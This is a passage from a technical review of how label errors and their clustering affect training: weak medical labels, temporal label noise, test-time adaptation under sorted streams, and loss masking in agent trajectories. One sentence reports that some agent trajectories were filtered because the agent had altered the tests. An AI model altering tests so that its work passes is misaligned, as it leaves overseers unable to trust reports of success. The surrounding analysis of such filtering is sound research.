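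The average doesn't show a serious failure on one of the 15 labels, "No Finding", which applies to more than half of the X-rays. Copying an "abnormal" judgement to this label marks a sick patient as healthy. With 50 expert labels and 50,000 weak ones, the student's AUC for "No Finding" was 0.284, much worse than guessing.

The error rates were not truly matched here either, because 28.3% is the error rate of the single normal-or-abnormal judgement, and the rate for each disease after copying can be very different.

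The reversal may also depend on the amount of data. Random flips at a rate below one half don't change the correct ranking of the images, just as they don't change the order of Angluin and Laird's candidate rules. With enough images, a student trained on random flips should therefore overtake one limited by BiomedCLIP's coarse judgement. Xu and colleagues tested the random flips on the X-rays with only 5,000 weak labels, a tenth of the number used for PatchCamelyon.

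Random flips also lowered performance when expert labels were plentiful. With 1,000 expert labels on ISIC, adding 5,000 weak labels with random flips reduced the AUC from 0.854 to 0.813. Xu and colleagues' theory predicts that labels with independent errors never make a student worse. But in the experiments, each weak label had the same weight in the loss as an expert label, so the weak labels could add more noise than information.

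They also tried training methods designed for noisy labels. On ISIC with 1,000 expert labels, one such method, Co-teaching, scored 0.755, compared with 0.624 for ordinary training on the same mixture. But elsewhere the paper gives 0.733 for what appears to be the same ordinary training, which would make the gain small. Both methods scored well below the 0.854 from expert labels alone.

The systematic errors in these experiments depend on what each image shows, not on time, since the images have no order. The results establish that, at least on PatchCamelyon, it matters whether errors can be predicted from the input. The experiments don't test errors that persist through a recording regardless of its content, which an annotator's habit or a sticky brake can also produce.

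### Labels whose error rate changes over time

Nagaraj, Gerych and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Time Series under Temporal Label Noise*, studied sequences whose labels vary in reliability over time. For example, people report their drinking more accurately in some seasons than in others, and clinical notes may contain more mistakes when a ward is busy. The paper appeared in 2025 as *Learning under Temporal Label Noise*; the figures here are from the 2024 edition.

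They describe the errors with a matrix $Q_t$ for each time step $t$. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the record shows label $j$ when the true label is $i$. If $Q_t$ is known, training can allow for it. The classifier $h$ reads the inputs up to time $t$ and predicts the true label, and the matrix converts this into a prediction of the recorded label $\tilde y_t$. The loss then compares the converted prediction with the record:

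$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t\bigl(\tilde y_t,\;Q_t^{\top}h(x_{1:t})\bigr).$$

Suppose a classifier gives "asleep" a probability of 0.9, but the recorded label is "awake". The ordinary log loss is $-\ln 0.1$, or 2.30. If 5% of labels are flipped at that time of night, the classifier's prediction implies a 0.14 probability that the recorded label is "awake", and the loss adjusted for flips is 1.97. If 40% are flipped, the probability is 0.42 and the adjusted loss is 0.87. A contradictory label therefore has less influence when labels are unreliable. Nagaraj and colleagues prove that the classifier that minimises this adjusted loss on average also best fits the true labels.

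They also tested a sequence version of Natarajan and colleagues' correction, which inverts the noise matrix. At a flip rate of 45%, this correction multiplies the loss on the recorded label by 5.5 and the loss on the opposite label by −4.5. It performed much worse than the other correction even with the true noise matrix, probably because such large multipliers make training unstable.

#### Estimating the noise from the recorded labels

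In practice, $Q_t$ is unknown, but with two labels we can estimate it from the range of the recorded frequencies. Suppose that at a certain time the probability of a recorded "awake" is never below 0.2 or above 0.7, even for the clearest inputs. The simplest explanation is that 20% of the true "asleep" labels and 30% of the true "awake" labels are flipped. This works only if the data includes some inputs whose true label is nearly certain, because otherwise genuine uncertainty can be mistaken for label noise.

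The paper's main method, TENOR, applies this principle to every time step. It searches for the noise matrices with the smallest volume that still account for the recorded labels. With two labels, this means choosing the narrowest range that contains the frequencies. One neural network, trained together with the classifier, produces the matrices for all time steps, so the estimated error rate usually changes gradually. A simpler method, VolMinTime, estimates a separate matrix for each step.

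Nagaraj and colleagues used one synthetic data set and four real ones, two of accelerometer readings and two of brain recordings. They treated the original labels as correct and flipped 30% of them on average. The table shows accuracy on correctly labelled test data for one of the accelerometer sets. VolMinNet, an existing method, assumes the error rate is constant.

| How the error rate changes over time | No correction | VolMinNet | VolMinTime | TENOR |
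|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 75.5% | 88.3% | 86.7% | 97.9% |
| Exponential | 70.0% | 81.3% | 79.5% | 96.6% |
| Linear | 72.9% | 81.9% | 81.8% | 94.9% |
| Sigmoidal | 74.0% | 81.6% | 83.1% | 98.2% |
| Sinusoidal | 76.0% | 86.5% | 85.3% | 98.3% |
| Rising for one label, falling for the other | 70.6% | 85.1% | 82.4% | 95.8% |

The average noise rate is 30% in every row, so the table also allows a comparison of noise patterns at the same average rate. Without correction, the pattern made a modest difference, with accuracy ranging from 70.0% to 76.0% and standard deviations of 2 to 5 points over ten runs. The pattern mattered somewhat more for VolMinNet, which assumes a constant noise rate and scored 2 to 7 points lower when that assumption was false.

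TENOR's advantage can't come only from modelling change over time, because it also beat VolMinNet by almost 10 points when the noise rate was constant. VolMinTime is the closer comparison, since it adapts VolMinNet's approach to allow a different matrix at each step. It scored higher than VolMinNet in only one of the five patterns where the rate changed, perhaps because it has to estimate many more parameters.

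A cleaner test kept the loss the same and gave the classifier either the true noise matrices or their average over time. Using the average consistently lowered accuracy, most clearly when the noise rate rose over time for one label and fell for the other. The label that is more reliable early in a sequence is then less reliable later, and averaging removes this change.

Accounting for the noise did not help on every task. On the other real data sets, with the rising-and-falling pattern, TENOR beat the next-best method by 7 points on one and 4 on another, but on a sleep-detection task it scored 70.4%, compared with 70.3% for VolMinNet. TENOR estimated the noise in that task more accurately than any other method, so something other than label noise probably limited accuracy.

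Nagaraj's *Time Series Under Temporal Label Noise* reports a sharper contrast for foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data before being adapted to a task. Time-series foundation models tolerated label noise surprisingly well, but that tolerance collapsed when the noise varied over time.

### Why a changing rate is different from errors that predict one another

The noise in these experiments changes with time, but one error does not make the next more likely. Nagaraj and colleagues' proofs write the probability of the whole recorded sequence as a product over time steps:

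$$p(\tilde y_{1:T}\mid x_{1:T})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}q_t(\tilde y_t\mid x_{1:t}).$$

Flips at different steps are therefore independent, given the inputs and the true labels. This assumption is stronger than the paper's own description of annotation suggests, because the paper also argues that neighbouring points labelled together are more likely to be wrong together.

Two hypothetical sets of long sleep recordings show the difference. In both, 20% of the labels are wrong.

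- In the late-shift set, every recording has an error rate of 5% in its first half and 35% in its second half.
- In the two-annotator set, half of the recordings come from a careful annotator who errs 5% of the time throughout, and the other half from a careless one who errs 35% of the time throughout.

If an analyst picks a wrong label at random, the chance that the next label in the same recording is also wrong is about 31% in both sets:

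$$\frac{0.05^2+0.35^2}{0.05+0.35}=0.3125.$$

The errors therefore look equally clustered in both sets. In the late-shift set, the time of night accounts for all of the clustering, so once the analyst knows the time, earlier errors don't help predict whether the next label is wrong. In the two-annotator set, the error rate is 20% at every time of night, so even a perfect estimate of $Q_t$ would be constant, and the analyst can infer which annotator was at work only from the earlier errors.

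Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of one noise pattern for all recordings may not hold when annotators differ. They suggest methods that model several annotators or several groups of noise patterns. The disagreement among the twelve experts who scored one night's sleep suggests that differences between annotators can be large.

The loss correction can still work in the two-annotator set if the classifier takes only the sensor readings as input and the annotators' errors are unrelated to those readings. The persistent errors then only reduce precision, as with Natarajan and colleagues' correction.

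A model that also receives the earlier labels could learn to continue the errors, as in the two-source example. Nagaraj and colleagues' classifiers don't receive earlier labels, so their experiments can't show whether this happens.

### Models that adapt to their own predictions

Arrangement in time matters much more when a model keeps learning while in use. In test-time adaptation, a trained model adjusts itself to unlabelled inputs as they arrive. For example, a vision system trained in clear weather might adapt to rain. The weather causes this change in inputs, whereas a cloned policy causes its own covariate shift through its actions.

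In *NOTE*, Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022) tested adaptation methods on streams of the same images in two orders. One was random, and in the other, images of the same class tended to arrive together. Only the order could therefore account for a difference in results. However, the experiment varied the order of the inputs rather than the order of label errors, so any clustering in the errors comes from the model.

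#### How a sorted stream misleads batch statistics

Many image models contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each internal feature $z$:

$$\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}\cdot\gamma+\beta.$$

During ordinary use, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the feature in the training data, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Many adaptation methods replace the training statistics with those of the latest batch of test images. If rain darkens every image, subtracting the batch mean removes the darkness.

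Normalising with a batch's own statistics goes wrong if the images in the batch share a class. Suppose that a feature averages 4 for cars and 0 for pedestrians, and that the next layer treats a positive normalised value as evidence of a car. In an evenly mixed batch, the mean is 2, so cars usually come out positive and pedestrians negative. In a batch containing only cars, the mean is 4, so subtracting it removes the information that identified them as cars, and about half come out negative.

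#### How entropy minimisation reinforces a bias

Some methods, such as TENT, also adjust the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ to reduce the entropy of the model's predictions,

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$. Entropy is low when the model is confident, so minimising it makes the model more certain of whatever it already predicts. With two classes, let $s$ be the score in favour of the first class and $p$ its probability. Then

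$$\frac{dH}{ds}=-s\,p(1-p).$$

Gradient descent therefore raises positive scores and lowers negative ones, whether or not the prediction is right.

The adjustable parameters affect all images at once. If a batch contains five images with a score of +1 and five with a score of −1, their effects on a shared shift cancel out. If nine have a score of +1 and one has a score of −1, the shift moves upward and carries the tenth image towards the majority class. If similar batches keep arriving, the model eventually assigns the tenth image to the majority class and predicts that class for everything. The loss does not penalise this, because a model that always predicts the same class with certainty has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value.

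#### The measured effect of stream order

The table shows error rates on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of damage such as noise and blur. The model was trained on undamaged photographs, and batches contained 64 images.

| Method | Random order | Classes arrive in clusters |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 42.3% | 42.3% |
| Batch statistics | 21.6% | 73.4% |
| Batch statistics and entropy minimisation (TENT) | 18.8% | 76.4% |
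| LAME | 44.1% | 36.2% |
| NOTE | 20.1% | 21.1% |

Batch statistics halved the error rate in random order and raised it by 31 points in clustered order. Entropy minimisation added another 3 points, so the statistics caused nearly all of the increase. A completely collapsed model, which gives the same answer for every image, would be wrong 90% of the time because CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes. The average error rates are lower than that, so they don't show that any model ended up predicting a single class.

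Stronger clustering generally made the adaptation methods worse. Larger batches helped because they were more likely to contain several classes, but they delay the model's responses. A running average of the statistics over many batches sometimes helped too. On CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes, it reduced the error rate in clustered order from 65.0% to 49.6%. The same method had an error rate of 46.5% in random order. On CIFAR-10-C, the error rate with the running average was still 63.6%.

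LAME, the exception in the table, adjusts the model's output probabilities and leaves its parameters unchanged. Gong and colleagues attribute its performance to the way it discourages departures from the original predictions. That would explain why LAME did little harm, but not why its error rate was 6 points lower than the unadapted model's when images arrived grouped by class. Neighbouring images in such a stream often share a class, and a method that uses this can benefit from the grouping.

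Streams recorded in the real world gave similar results. On driving images with added rain, kept in their original order, the error rate was 12.3% without adaptation, 35.4% with batch statistics and 39.6% with TENT. On accelerometer data from people's daily activities, batch statistics raised the error rate from 62.6% to 68.6%.

### NOTE's two remedies

NOTE changes both the normalisation and the choice of images used for adaptation. Its normalisation layer starts from the training statistics and corrects them separately for each image, so the other images in the batch have no influence. The correction applies only if the image's own mean or variance is far from the training value. For the mean, the layer uses

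$$\mu=\bar\mu+\psi(\tilde\mu-\bar\mu;\,\alpha s),$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the training mean, $\tilde\mu$ is the image's mean and $s$ is the standard error that an ordinary image would have. The function $\psi$ returns zero if the difference is smaller than $\alpha s$, and otherwise moves it towards zero by $\alpha s$. Gong and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 4. If the training mean is 0 and $s$ is 0.1, an image with a mean of 0.3 gets no correction, while one with a mean of 1 is normalised with a mean of 0.6.

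The other remedy is a memory of 64 images that imitates a random sample of the stream:

1. While the memory has room, each new image enters it with the class that the model predicts.
2. Once the memory is full, an image whose predicted class is not the most common one in memory replaces a random image from the most common class.
3. An image from the most common class replaces a random image of its own class with probability $m/n$, where $m$ is the number of images of that class in memory and $n$ is the number seen so far. This gives early and late images a similar chance of being in memory.

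After every 64 test images, the model updates its normalisation statistics slightly and takes one entropy-minimising step, using the memory instead of the latest images.

The new normalisation layer accounted for most of the improvement on CIFAR-10-C. Without any adaptation, it had an error rate of 24.6% in either order, because it never uses a batch. In clustered order, the memory with ordinary normalisation had an error rate of 27.5%, and the memory with the new layer had 21.1%. Balancing the memory by class made little difference. A version that sampled evenly over time but ignored the predicted classes had error rates of 20.5% on CIFAR-10-C and 48.2% on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 21.1% and 47.0% for the full method.

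Order still mattered on ImageNet-C, which has 1,000 classes. NOTE's error rate was 70.3% in random order and 80.6% when Gong and colleagues sorted the stream by class. Any 64 consecutive images in the sorted stream come from two or three classes, and NOTE's memory of 64 images can't represent all 1,000 classes at once. On the recorded streams, NOTE clearly reduced the error rate for the accelerometer data, from 62.6% without adaptation to 51.0%. On the rainy driving images, the change from 12.3% to 10.9% was smaller than the variation between runs.

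The balancing also relies on predicted classes, since the true ones are unavailable. If a model mistakes most cyclists for pedestrians, the memory will store them as pedestrians, and entropy minimisation will strengthen the mistake even if the memory is balanced across predicted classes.

A developer who trains on a fixed data set can shuffle the examples before forming batches, which is simpler than using a memory. Shuffling prevents a long run of similar examples from dominating a batch, but it leaves the labels unchanged. An annotator's habit still affects every label in a recording, and BiomedCLIP's mistakes still occur on the same kinds of image. If the developer shuffles whole trajectories, the steps within each one stay in order, so a sequence model still trains on earlier errors followed by later ones.

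## What happens when errors in trajectories are masked, corrected or kept

Shuffling leaves every wrong step in place, but a developer who knows that a trajectory contains mistakes can change what the model learns from it. There are four common treatments:

- Discard the whole trajectory.
- Keep it and train on every step, including the wrong ones.
- Mask the loss, which leaves a wrong step in the model's context but excludes it from the training loss.
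- Add a correction after the wrong step.

### What the four accounts predict

| Account | Discard | Keep whole | Mask the loss | Add a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors average out | Removes wrong votes, and some right ones with them | Harmless if right steps lead and there are enough trajectories | Removes only the wrong votes | Adds right votes |
| A hidden cause biases the learner | Bias remains in the other trajectories | Bias remains | Bias remains unless the mask detects the disturbance | Bias shrinks if corrections show the intended action |
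| The learner makes its own errors correlated | Little change | Little change | Little change | Helps if corrections show the model trying something new |
| Past errors are evidence of more | Errors stop predicting errors, but the model sees no recoveries | Errors predict more errors | Errors predict a recovery, if the trajectory contains one | Errors predict a correction |

We can use the windy flight to predict what happens when errors have a hidden cause. Wind shifts every recorded action a little, so no single step looks like a failure, and the flights that remain after throwing out the worst ones still contain errors from the same wind. Corrections would help if they came from the pilot, who could say what to do in each recorded position.

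In the two-source example, an error at the first step raises the probability of another from 10% to 68%. If every wrong step is masked, the only training targets left are right steps, including those that follow errors. A model that fits those targets perfectly acts correctly even after an error. Discarding every trajectory that contains an error also removes the wrong targets, but it leaves the model with no examples of what to do after a mistake.

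Several accounts predict that masking errors helps, so a gain from masking doesn't show which account is right. Comparing error-free trajectories with flawed ones is more informative. If errors only add noise, training on error-free data should work at least as well as training on the same amount of flawed data.

### How a masked loss works

Ouyang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *RS-Claw-Evolution*, write the masked loss for an agent trajectory of $T$ turns as

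$$L_{\text{mask}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}m_t\sum_{k}\log P_\theta(a_{t,k}\mid\tau_t,a_{t,<k}).$$

Here $a_{t,k}$ is token $k$ of the agent's action at turn $t$, and $\tau_t$ is the history up to that point: the task, the earlier actions and their results. The mask $m_t$ is 0 if the action triggered an error and 1 otherwise.

Suppose an agent has to report the average surface temperature in a satellite image. The log below is invented, and its fifth column gives the probability the model assigns to each whole action before training on it.

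| Turn | Action | Result | $m_t$ | Probability | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the image files | Two file names | 1 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| 2 | Call the temperature tool without choosing a band | Error message: no band chosen | 0 | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| 3 | Read the tool's documentation | Explanation of the band setting | 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Call the tool again with a band | Average temperature | 1 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
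| 5 | Submit the answer | Task ends | 1 | 0.9 | 0.11 |

Without the mask, the total loss is about 2.7, and the largest part comes from the failed call, so training would make the model more likely to repeat that call. With the mask, the loss is about 1.5. The failed call and its error message stay in the context for turns 3 to 5, so the model learns to read the documentation after such a message. If the developer deleted turn 2 instead, the model would learn to read the documentation without seeing why the agent did so.

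The mask stops training from directly raising the probability of the failed call but doesn't lower it. The probability may still change as the model learns from the other turns.

### Masking errors in agent training

Ouyang and colleagues trained small models to analyse satellite data by writing code and calling specialised tools. They used 12 training tasks and 176 test tasks, and compared three training sets, each with 1,200 trajectories (100 per training task). One set contained only error-free trajectories, whose code people had checked. The other two contained the same successful trajectories from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which had made mistakes and recovered. The researchers masked the mistakes in one of these sets and trained on every turn in the other.

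| Training data | 4B model: tasks solved | 4B model: turns with an error | 8B model: tasks solved | 8B model: turns with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 45.8% | 19.3% | 53.1% |
| Error-free | 33.5% | 57.4% | 35.2% | 57.8% |
| Flawed, unmasked | 37.5% | 36.9% | 44.9% | 23.7% |
| Flawed, masked | 41.5% | 31.6% | 46.6% | 18.0% |

Both models performed better after training on flawed trajectories than on error-free ones, even when the errors were not masked. If errors only added noise, the error-free set should have produced better models. Models trained on that set made errors in a larger share of turns than before training, which fits the idea that they had never learned what to do after a failed call. However, the error-free trajectories followed checked code and may have been less varied than the sampled ones, which would also make them less useful.

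The evidence for masking itself is weaker. Masking raised the number of solved tasks by seven for the 4B model and three for the 8B model. With 176 test tasks, the standard error of each success rate is almost 4 percentage points, so chance could account for both gains. The share of turns with an error fell by more than 5 percentage points in both models. But the same error check identifies both the turns to mask and the turns counted as errors, so this result shows only that masking reduces errors that this check can detect.

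Ouyang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which raised the 4B model's success rate from 41.5% to 65.9%. Reinforcement learning usually scores a whole trajectory, so a failed call in a successful trajectory can receive credit. Their method sets that credit to zero. It also removes the penalty a recovery would otherwise receive when a successful trajectory scores below its group's average. Without these two changes, the success rate was 63.1%, or five fewer tasks.

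In a larger test, *SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained models to fix software bugs using about 18,000 trajectories from a much larger model. It tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from software projects. It also tried a curriculum that starts with shorter trajectories and adds longer ones later.

| Training method | 8B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| No training on these trajectories | 7.6% | 23.2% |
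| Ordinary training | 39.4% | 48.8% |
| Curriculum only | 40.2% | 50.4% |
| Masking only | 41.8% | 51.8% |
| Masking and curriculum | 42.2% | 52.6% |

Masking added between 2.0 and 3.0 points in all four comparisons, or 10 to 15 tasks. Each gain is small enough to be chance, but a modest real effect is likely because all four comparisons showed one. Most of the improvement came from the trajectories themselves, since ordinary training on them raised the 8B model's score by almost 32 points.

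Their mask searches terminal output for error messages. It exempts errors from reproducing a bug or running tests, presumably because a failing test is often the intended result at that stage. However, the paper's introduction lists failing tests among the masked errors, so the mask's exact scope is unclear.

Tao and colleagues also tested which trajectories to discard. The 8B model solved 40.4% of tasks after training on all 14,600 successful trajectories. Removing about 500 low-quality ones, such as those in which the agent had altered the tests, raised this to 41.0%. Adding 4,000 unsuccessful trajectories, in which the agent had found the right file but failed to fix the bug, raised it to 42.2%. These gains were three and six tasks, so they are weak evidence about which filter is best. But the failed attempts did no obvious harm, even though their wrong edits would usually have remained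 in the loss, because a wrong edit seldom produces an error message.

The final score of a complete training pipeline doesn't isolate the effect of masking errors. ROME, an agent model described in *Let It Flow* (2025), solved 57.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Its developers trained it on more than a million trajectories, through continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning with errors masked, and reinforcement learning.

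### Errors followed at once by corrections

An experiment from August 2024 suggests that masking is sometimes unnecessary. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models from scratch on school mathematics problems. A program wrote the problems and their solutions, so the researchers could control every mistake. Each problem defines a chain of quantities, such as the number of backpacks in a school, and the solution computes them one at a time. A model's most common mistake is to start computing a quantity before it has computed everything that quantity depends on.

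The researchers inserted this mistake into the training solutions. At the start of each step, with probability $p$, they added a quantity that was not yet computable, followed by a marker meaning "go back". After each marker, they added another mistake with the same probability; otherwise, the correct step followed.

All models trained on the same number of tokens, so training data with more mistakes contained fewer problems. The table gives the average accuracy over all test sets.

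| Probability of an inserted mistake | Trained on the mistakes | Mistakes masked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.8% | n/a |
| 5% | 93.3% | 93.1% |
| 10% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| 20% | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 97.7% |

More mistakes in the training data gave better results, with the largest gains on problems longer than any in that data. In one test set, accuracy on the hardest problems rose from 78% to 94% when $p$ was 50%. Masking the mistakes changed the average by at most 0.2 points.

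The structure of the mistakes helps explain why the models didn't copy them. Ye and colleagues give the example of a step with two correct continuations and eight possible mistakes. With $p=0.5$, each correct continuation has a probability of 0.25 and each mistake about 0.06, so sampling at low temperature strongly favours the correct ones. The marker also ends every mistake immediately, and one mistake doesn't change the probability of the next, so the data gives a model no reason to treat past mistakes as evidence that more will follow.

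Models trained with $p=0.2$ used the marker fewer than 0.3 times per test problem, even without masking. With $p=0.5$, they used it two to four times on harder problems, and masking reduced this number. Masking may prevent some wasted steps even where it doesn't improve accuracy.

Ye and colleagues also found that a model's mistakes were much easier to detect than to correct. In a model trained only on correct solutions, a simple classifier reading its internal activations could tell with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to compute. But when the researchers used the classifier to make the model try again after a detected mistake, accuracy on the hardest problems rose only from 78% to about 80%.

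Teaching correction later was difficult too. Fine-tuning a small number of added weights on the same data didn't significantly improve a model that had learned from correct solutions alone. Fine-tuning all the weights worked, but took as much computation as training on the flawed data from the start. Fine-tuning did improve models in later studies, perhaps because those models had already seen many kinds of mistakes and corrections in ordinary text.

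### Recovery from a model's own failed attempts

Natural solutions rarely correct each mistake at once, and a program can't always say which step is wrong. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Recovery*, avoid both problems by using failed solutions as starting points:

1. The model attempts each problem eight times, and a program checks the final answers.
2. The researchers cut each failed attempt at its midpoint.
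3. The model continues five times from the cut.
4. The researchers keep the continuations that reach the correct answer and train the model on them, with the loss masked on the failed first half.

They compared this with training on ordinary correct solutions, using 6,000 examples in each case. The models were from the R1-Distill-Qwen family, and the problems were difficult mathematics questions.

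| Model and test | Before training | Correct solutions only | Recovery data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 30.0% | 34.7% | 37.5% |
| 7B, Minerva | 37.6% | 46.7% | 47.8% |
| 14B, AIME 2025 | 40.0% | 43.3% | 45.3% |
| 14B, Minerva | 43.8% | 47.4% | 50.7% |

Training on recovery data gave higher scores than training on correct solutions in all 14 combinations of model and test, including tests of programming and science. The average advantage was about 1.4 points at both model sizes. This is much smaller than the rise from 30.0% to 37.5% that the paper's abstract reports for AIME 2025, because training on correct solutions produced more than half of that rise.

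The comparison doesn't show that the models learned to recover from errors. A solution that ends with the wrong answer may still be correct at its midpoint, so some of the masked halves may contain no mistake. The recovery data also comes only from problems that the model sometimes fails, whereas the ordinary correct solutions can include solutions to problems it always solves, so some of the advantage could come from training on harder problems.

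Cutting the failed attempts at three-quarters of their length instead of half should leave more mistakes in the context. For the 7B model, this raised the AIME 2024 score from 56.7% to 60.0% but lowered the scores on several other tests. If seeing more errors simply helped, the scores would have changed more consistently.

### Expert corrections from states the student reached

A model that recovers by itself can only demonstrate recoveries it already knows how to make. *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) adapts DAgger to software agents, using a stronger model as the expert. The student model starts a task, and at a random point within the first 30 turns the expert takes over and finishes it. The researchers keep the trajectories that pass all the software tests, then train the student on the expert's turns while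 masking the student's own.

A 32B student initially solved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Further training on 3,000 trajectories written entirely by the expert raised this to 36.0%. Training instead on a mixture of 2,000 such trajectories and 961 with expert corrections raised it to 40.0%, which is 20 more tasks than with the expert trajectories alone, from slightly less data. This supports the covariate shift account, because the corrections begin in states that the student produced.

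Without a mask on the student's turns, the 32B student solved only 31.8% and lost almost all the benefit. A 7B student scored 17% on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller benchmark, with or without the mask, up from 13.3% before training.

The 32B result is the largest effect of masking in these studies, but it doesn't isolate the effect of masking errors, because Lauffer and colleagues masked everything the student wrote, including its correct steps. They also found that the 32B student became much worse after training on its own successful trajectories, so the mask may have helped by preventing imitation of a weaker model in general, not just its errors.

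#### Loops that pass the tests

The researchers also removed trajectories that solved their tasks but in which the agent took the same action three times in a row or read files at least 20 times in a row. These made up 3.6% of the data for the 32B student and 8.5% for the 7B student. Leaving them in lowered the 32B student's score from 40.0% to 36.4% and the 7B student's from 17% to 11%, which was below the 7B student's score before training.

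This resembles the finding of Pipis and colleagues that a small share of looping traces can have a large effect. Lauffer and colleagues explain that long runs of nearly identical actions have an outsized influence on training. But a loop in the student's masked turns adds nothing directly to the loss, so this explanation works only if the expert looped too. The expert might have continued the student's loop, since nothing in its context showed that another model had written the earlier turns. In the 7B experiment, the expert was an open 32B model, and such models often get stuck in loops.

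#### Keeping the mistake in view

*Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a student model benefits from seeing its mistake beside the correction. Four student models worked in two environments, a customer-service benchmark and a simulated online shop. An expert model read every turn of their trajectories and, for each wrong action, wrote a better action and a critique explaining the mistake.

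The table gives averages over the eight combinations of student and environment, calculated from the paper's results.

| What the student learned to produce after a wrong action | Average success |
|---|---|
| No training | 42.8% |
| Corrected action, with the mistake removed from the context | 51.2% |
| Corrected action, with the mistake kept | 52.5% |
| Critique, with the mistake kept | 57.4% |
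| Critique and corrected action, with the mistake kept | 59.5% |

Keeping the mistake in context added only 1.3 points on average. One student, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, gained 5.5 points in both environments, and the others changed by less than 2 points in either direction. The critiques accounted for most of the improvement, even in the version that never trained on a corrected action, so explaining why an action was wrong apparently taught the students to avoid it.

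The method doesn't teach the student to notice mistakes on its own. In the versions that keep the mistake, a message marks the student's last action as incorrect before the critique or correction begins. After training, the student gets no such message, so the improvement must come mainly from making better decisions in the first place.

### When imitation teaches persistence

Imitating a successful expert can also teach a model a harmful habit that involves no obvious mistake. Zeng and colleagues trained three of their smaller student models to imitate the expert's complete trajectories. In the online shop, the expert succeeded 53.1% of the time, but the students' success rates fell from between 24.3% and 43.1% to between 15.0% and 19.1%. The students kept searching for new items until they ran out of turns. Imitation worked well on the customer-service tasks, so the failure depends on the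 environment.

An error mask is unlikely to prevent this kind of persistence, because one more search is a valid command and triggers no error message. Searching again is often reasonable, and is a mistake only when the agent has already searched enough.

### Mistakes that produce no error message

The same weakness affects mistaken beliefs. In the invented satellite log, suppose the user wanted an image from 2021 and the agent used one from 2020 throughout. Every call that depends on this choice runs normally, so the mask still removes only turn 2. The model then trains on all the steps that follow from the wrong choice.

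A check of the final answer would catch this mistake if it changed the answer. Ouyang and colleagues keep only trajectories with a correct final answer, and most of the other studies apply a similar filter. But some persistent mistakes don't affect the result, such as the loops in Lauffer and colleagues' data. Others remain because a developer deliberately keeps failed trajectories, as Tao and colleagues did. In their study, the main failures late in training were wrong fixes and edits in the wrong place, which often produce no immediate error message.

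The two-source example shows how much a partial mask can achieve. Suppose that a wrong step has probability $q$ after some history, and that the mask catches a share $c$ of wrong steps at random. Among the remaining training targets, the share of wrong steps is

$$q'=\frac{(1-c)\,q}{1-cq}.$$

After one early error, $q$ is about 68%. A mask that catches half of the wrong steps lowers it to 51%, so greedy decoding still repeats the mistake. The mask has to catch more than 52% of the wrong steps to make the right action more probable than the wrong one, and more than 77% after two early errors. In practice, the caught steps are not a random sample of the wrong ones. If failed calls produce error messages and mistaken beliefs don't, the mask may remove nearly all the brief errors and almost none of the persistent ones.

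An expert that reads the whole trajectory can catch more mistakes. Zeng and colleagues' expert had information the student lacked, such as reference actions and the criteria for success, so it could flag a wrong action even if it ran without an error. When the researchers withheld this information, the students' success on the customer-service tasks fell by 7.5 points on average. Detailed instructions about what counts as a mistake mattered less. Reliable correction therefore depends heavily on knowing the right answer, which is often unavailable outside benchmarks.

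None of these comparisons varies how errors cluster while holding the error rate fixed. Ye and colleagues varied the rate from 1% to 50%, but the errors were always independent. Masking and filtering lower the share of wrong training targets and also break up runs of mistakes, so the gains could come from either change. These comparisons therefore can't show how much harm the correlation itself does.
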